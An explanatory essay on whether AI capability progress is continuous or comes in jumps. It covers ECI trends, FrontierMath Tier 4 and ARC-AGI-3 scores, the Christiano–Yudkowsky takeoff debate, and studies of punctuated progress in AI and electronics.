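OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. By OpenAI's figures, the share of problems solved in a 2024 American mathematics competition jumped from 12 per cent with GPT-4o to 74 per cent with o1. The score also depended on the test method, rising to 83 per cent when o1 answered each question 64 times and the most common answer counted.

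The main change in the aggregate was a steeper slope in the ECI. The score rose by 22 points between GPT-4o in May 2024 and o3 in April 2025, while the old rate of 6 points a year would have added only 5 or 6. That put AI nearly three years ahead of its old trend, but the gain was spread over 11 months and several releases. If reasoning had been a single jump, progress should then have returned to 6 points a year, and it didn't. A growth model with constant parameters would have missed the steeper slope, as it would have missed a jump, because nothing in the model would change the slope.

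### FrontierMath Tier 4

Tier 4 of FrontierMath consists of research-level problems written by professional mathematicians. The best score was about 5 per cent in July 2025. In October 2025 GPT-5 Pro set a record of 13 per cent, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6 per cent. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026), published by the Chinese outlet QbitAI, reports that it also solved the last problem that no earlier model had solved.

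The size of the jump depends on the scale used to measure it. The first two scores give a trend of 8 percentage points every three months, which would have led to 42 per cent by September 2026. Astra was 21 months ahead of that trend. But a score that can't exceed 100 per cent usually follows an S-curve, so it makes more sense to use the odds of solving a problem. These rose 2.8-fold in the first three months and 270-fold in the next 11. At the earlier pace, the 270-fold rise would have taken 16 months, so Astra was only five months ahead. Both estimates rely on a trend drawn through only two points, which is a very weak basis for comparison.

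The test also changed. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 problems in Tier 4 and removed another 7, according to the changelog of its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. If all 19 had wrong official answers, a perfect mathematician could have scored at most 62 per cent on the original version. The revision of the whole benchmark raised scores across the board but left the rankings broadly similar, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a digest of Epoch AI's posts. Some of the rise therefore came from fixing the test, but most of it has to be real, because corrections alone couldn't take a model from 13 per cent to nearly 98.

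The jump hardly shows in aggregate scores. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra's ECI score at launch was 166, only 2 points above its closest rival. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but trailed that rival in software engineering, 164 to 167. Extending the trend from GPT-5 gives an overall score of about 165. Epoch AI later gave Astra 169, which is still only three or four months ahead of the trend. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives the model 61 on another broad index, the same as its predecessor.

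AI went from failing nearly every problem in Tier 4 to solving nearly all of them while its general ability rose at about the usual rate. One explanation is that most of the problems are similarly difficult, so a model that improves steadily will go from solving almost none to almost all of them in a short time. Faster progress in mathematics than in other areas would have made the jump even quicker.

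Some jumps come almost entirely from how a model is tested. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games: 62.7 per cent in the standard setup and 99.9 per cent in one that preserved its earlier reasoning between requests. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives only the higher score in its opening summary.

### Christiano and Yudkowsky

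Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, argued in 2018 that AI would transform the world quickly but continuously. He reasoned that before anyone builds a system that does some valuable task very well, someone will build a slightly worse one, which many people will already be using and trying to improve. As a test, he proposed that if change is continuous, world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. That requires growth to average about 19 per cent a year for four years before it reaches 100 per cent.

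Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects a much more abrupt change. He argues that a small difference in design can have enormous effects, and his main example is evolution. Human brains are about three times as large as those of chimpanzees and have the same basic structure, but only humans have been to the Moon. Christiano replied that evolution wasn't selecting for the ability to develop technology, so it could easily have missed large improvements until they arose by chance. AI companies look for useful abilities on purpose, so he expects them to find the intermediate steps.

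This disagreement is partly about how thoroughly people have searched for improvements. AI Impacts found that jumps are most common in narrow, neglected features. That favours Christiano's view where companies compete hard, and Yudkowsky's where an ability matters but nobody has tried to measure or improve it.

The two also disagree about which measure is relevant. Yudkowsky accepted that quantities such as pretraining loss may follow a smooth curve, but argued that the curve doesn't show when a model will gain a particular dangerous ability. The ECI itself fits Christiano's view, but FrontierMath fits Yudkowsky's, since the ECI gave little indication that models would solve one set of problems within a year.

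Christiano and Yudkowsky once estimated the probability that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano said about 8 per cent and Yudkowsky at least 16 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. Yudkowsky had given this outcome about twice the probability that Christiano had, so it is modest evidence for his view, though both had thought it unlikely. Christiano's test based on world output remains open.

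### Possibilities nobody can list

Stuart Kauffman claims that nobody can list the adjacent possible in advance. This is an objection to any forecast of jumps, because predicting a jump requires a list of things that might suddenly become possible. One of his examples is a screwdriver, which can also open a tin of paint, wedge a door or serve as a weapon. Nobody can list all its uses, because new ones depend on objects and purposes that don't exist yet.

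Nuclear weapons fit the argument fairly well. They relied on a newly discovered physical process, and Grace notes that by the time people understood they were possible, they were already worth developing on a huge scale. The intercontinental missile doesn't fit, because the jump followed from two trends people could already measure. Existing AI benchmarks are more like the missile, because a forecaster can list the tasks and estimate when a model will pass each one, but can't do this for a task nobody has thought of.

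### Punctuated equilibrium

In evolutionary biology, *punctuated equilibrium* is the theory that species change little for long periods and then change rapidly. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (Baciak, Cellucci and Falkowski, 2026) applies this theory to AI. It divides AI's history since 1943 into five eras, and the period since the transformer into four epochs. According to the paper, each new epoch starts with a sudden event, such as the release of GPT-3, ChatGPT or o1, that makes the previous approach secondary.

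Their main quantitative evidence is that the ECI's growth rose from about 8 points a year to about 15 around April 2024. This is a change of slope, and it came several months before o1, the model they use to date the latest epoch. The earlier growth of about 8 points a year also isn't stasis. They describe the transformer and GPT-3 as discontinuities but don't measure how far either was ahead of its trend.

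They do define a transition mathematically, as a period when the *entropy* of the mix of AI systems in use, a measure of how evenly use is spread, rises faster than some critical rate. They leave the value of that rate to future work. The definition also conflicts with their own idea of a transition. If ten systems have equal shares, the entropy is 2.3. If one of them then takes over 91 per cent of use and the others keep 1 per cent each, the entropy falls to 0.5, so the most dramatic kind of takeover wouldn't count as a transition. A change in what people use also doesn't necessarily reflect a change in what AI can do. Baciak and colleagues say that ChatGPT was mainly a new way to package an existing model.

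*Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (Yin and Wang, 2026) provides better evidence of bursts. It analyzes 6.8 million attempts at 6,700 tasks in nine fields, including 10,439 algorithms for 385 AI tasks, and counts an attempt as a record if it beat the previous best. In all nine fields, records came in bursts with long gaps between them. The longer a field had gone without a record, the longer it was likely to wait for the next.

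Existing models don't reproduce this pattern. In Muth's model of trial and error, a thousand attempts produce seven or eight records, and ten times as many attempts add only two or three more. Yin and Wang found that records accumulate faster than that, but more slowly than attempts. In their model, a *radical* attempt replaces every component of a solution, while an *incremental* one changes a single component of the best solution so far. After each success, incremental search moves to a new component, where improvements are easier to find, so one record tends to lead to others. In this model, going from 1,000 to 10,000 attempts multiplies the number of records by about 7.5.

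The model gives a rough forecasting rule. If 100 attempts have passed since the last record, there is an even chance that the next will take at least 100 more, and about one chance in ten that it will take more than 900. The rule is useful in the short run, but its long-run forecasts are poor because early luck has lasting effects. It measures gaps in attempts rather than years, so if AI agents make attempts at much lower cost, the same gaps could pass in far less time. Yin and Wang also count records regardless of size, so a burst may consist of many tiny improvements.

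*Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (M'Hamdi and Jeong, 2026) does measure size, using 1.74 million records of electronic components. It defines an advance as a year in which the best products improve by at least 26 per cent. Among 29 capabilities, such as the speed of memory chips, 78 per cent of episodes of advance lasted only one year. This is not strong evidence of punctuation, because rare events are usually isolated even when they happen at random. In the study's larger sample of 204 capabilities, 11 per cent of years brought an advance. If such years fell at random, about 89 per cent of episodes would last one year.

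M'Hamdi and Jeong also tried to predict the advances. A simple model used four facts about a capability's history, and a fuller one added 20 market indicators, such as competition between manufacturers and the range of products on sale. In tests on later years, the fuller model did worse than the simple one in 15 years out of 19. When it gave an advance a 20 to 30 per cent chance, one happened only about 11 per cent of the time. The data didn't include prices, sales or what buyers needed, and M'Hamdi and Jeong suggest collecting these next.
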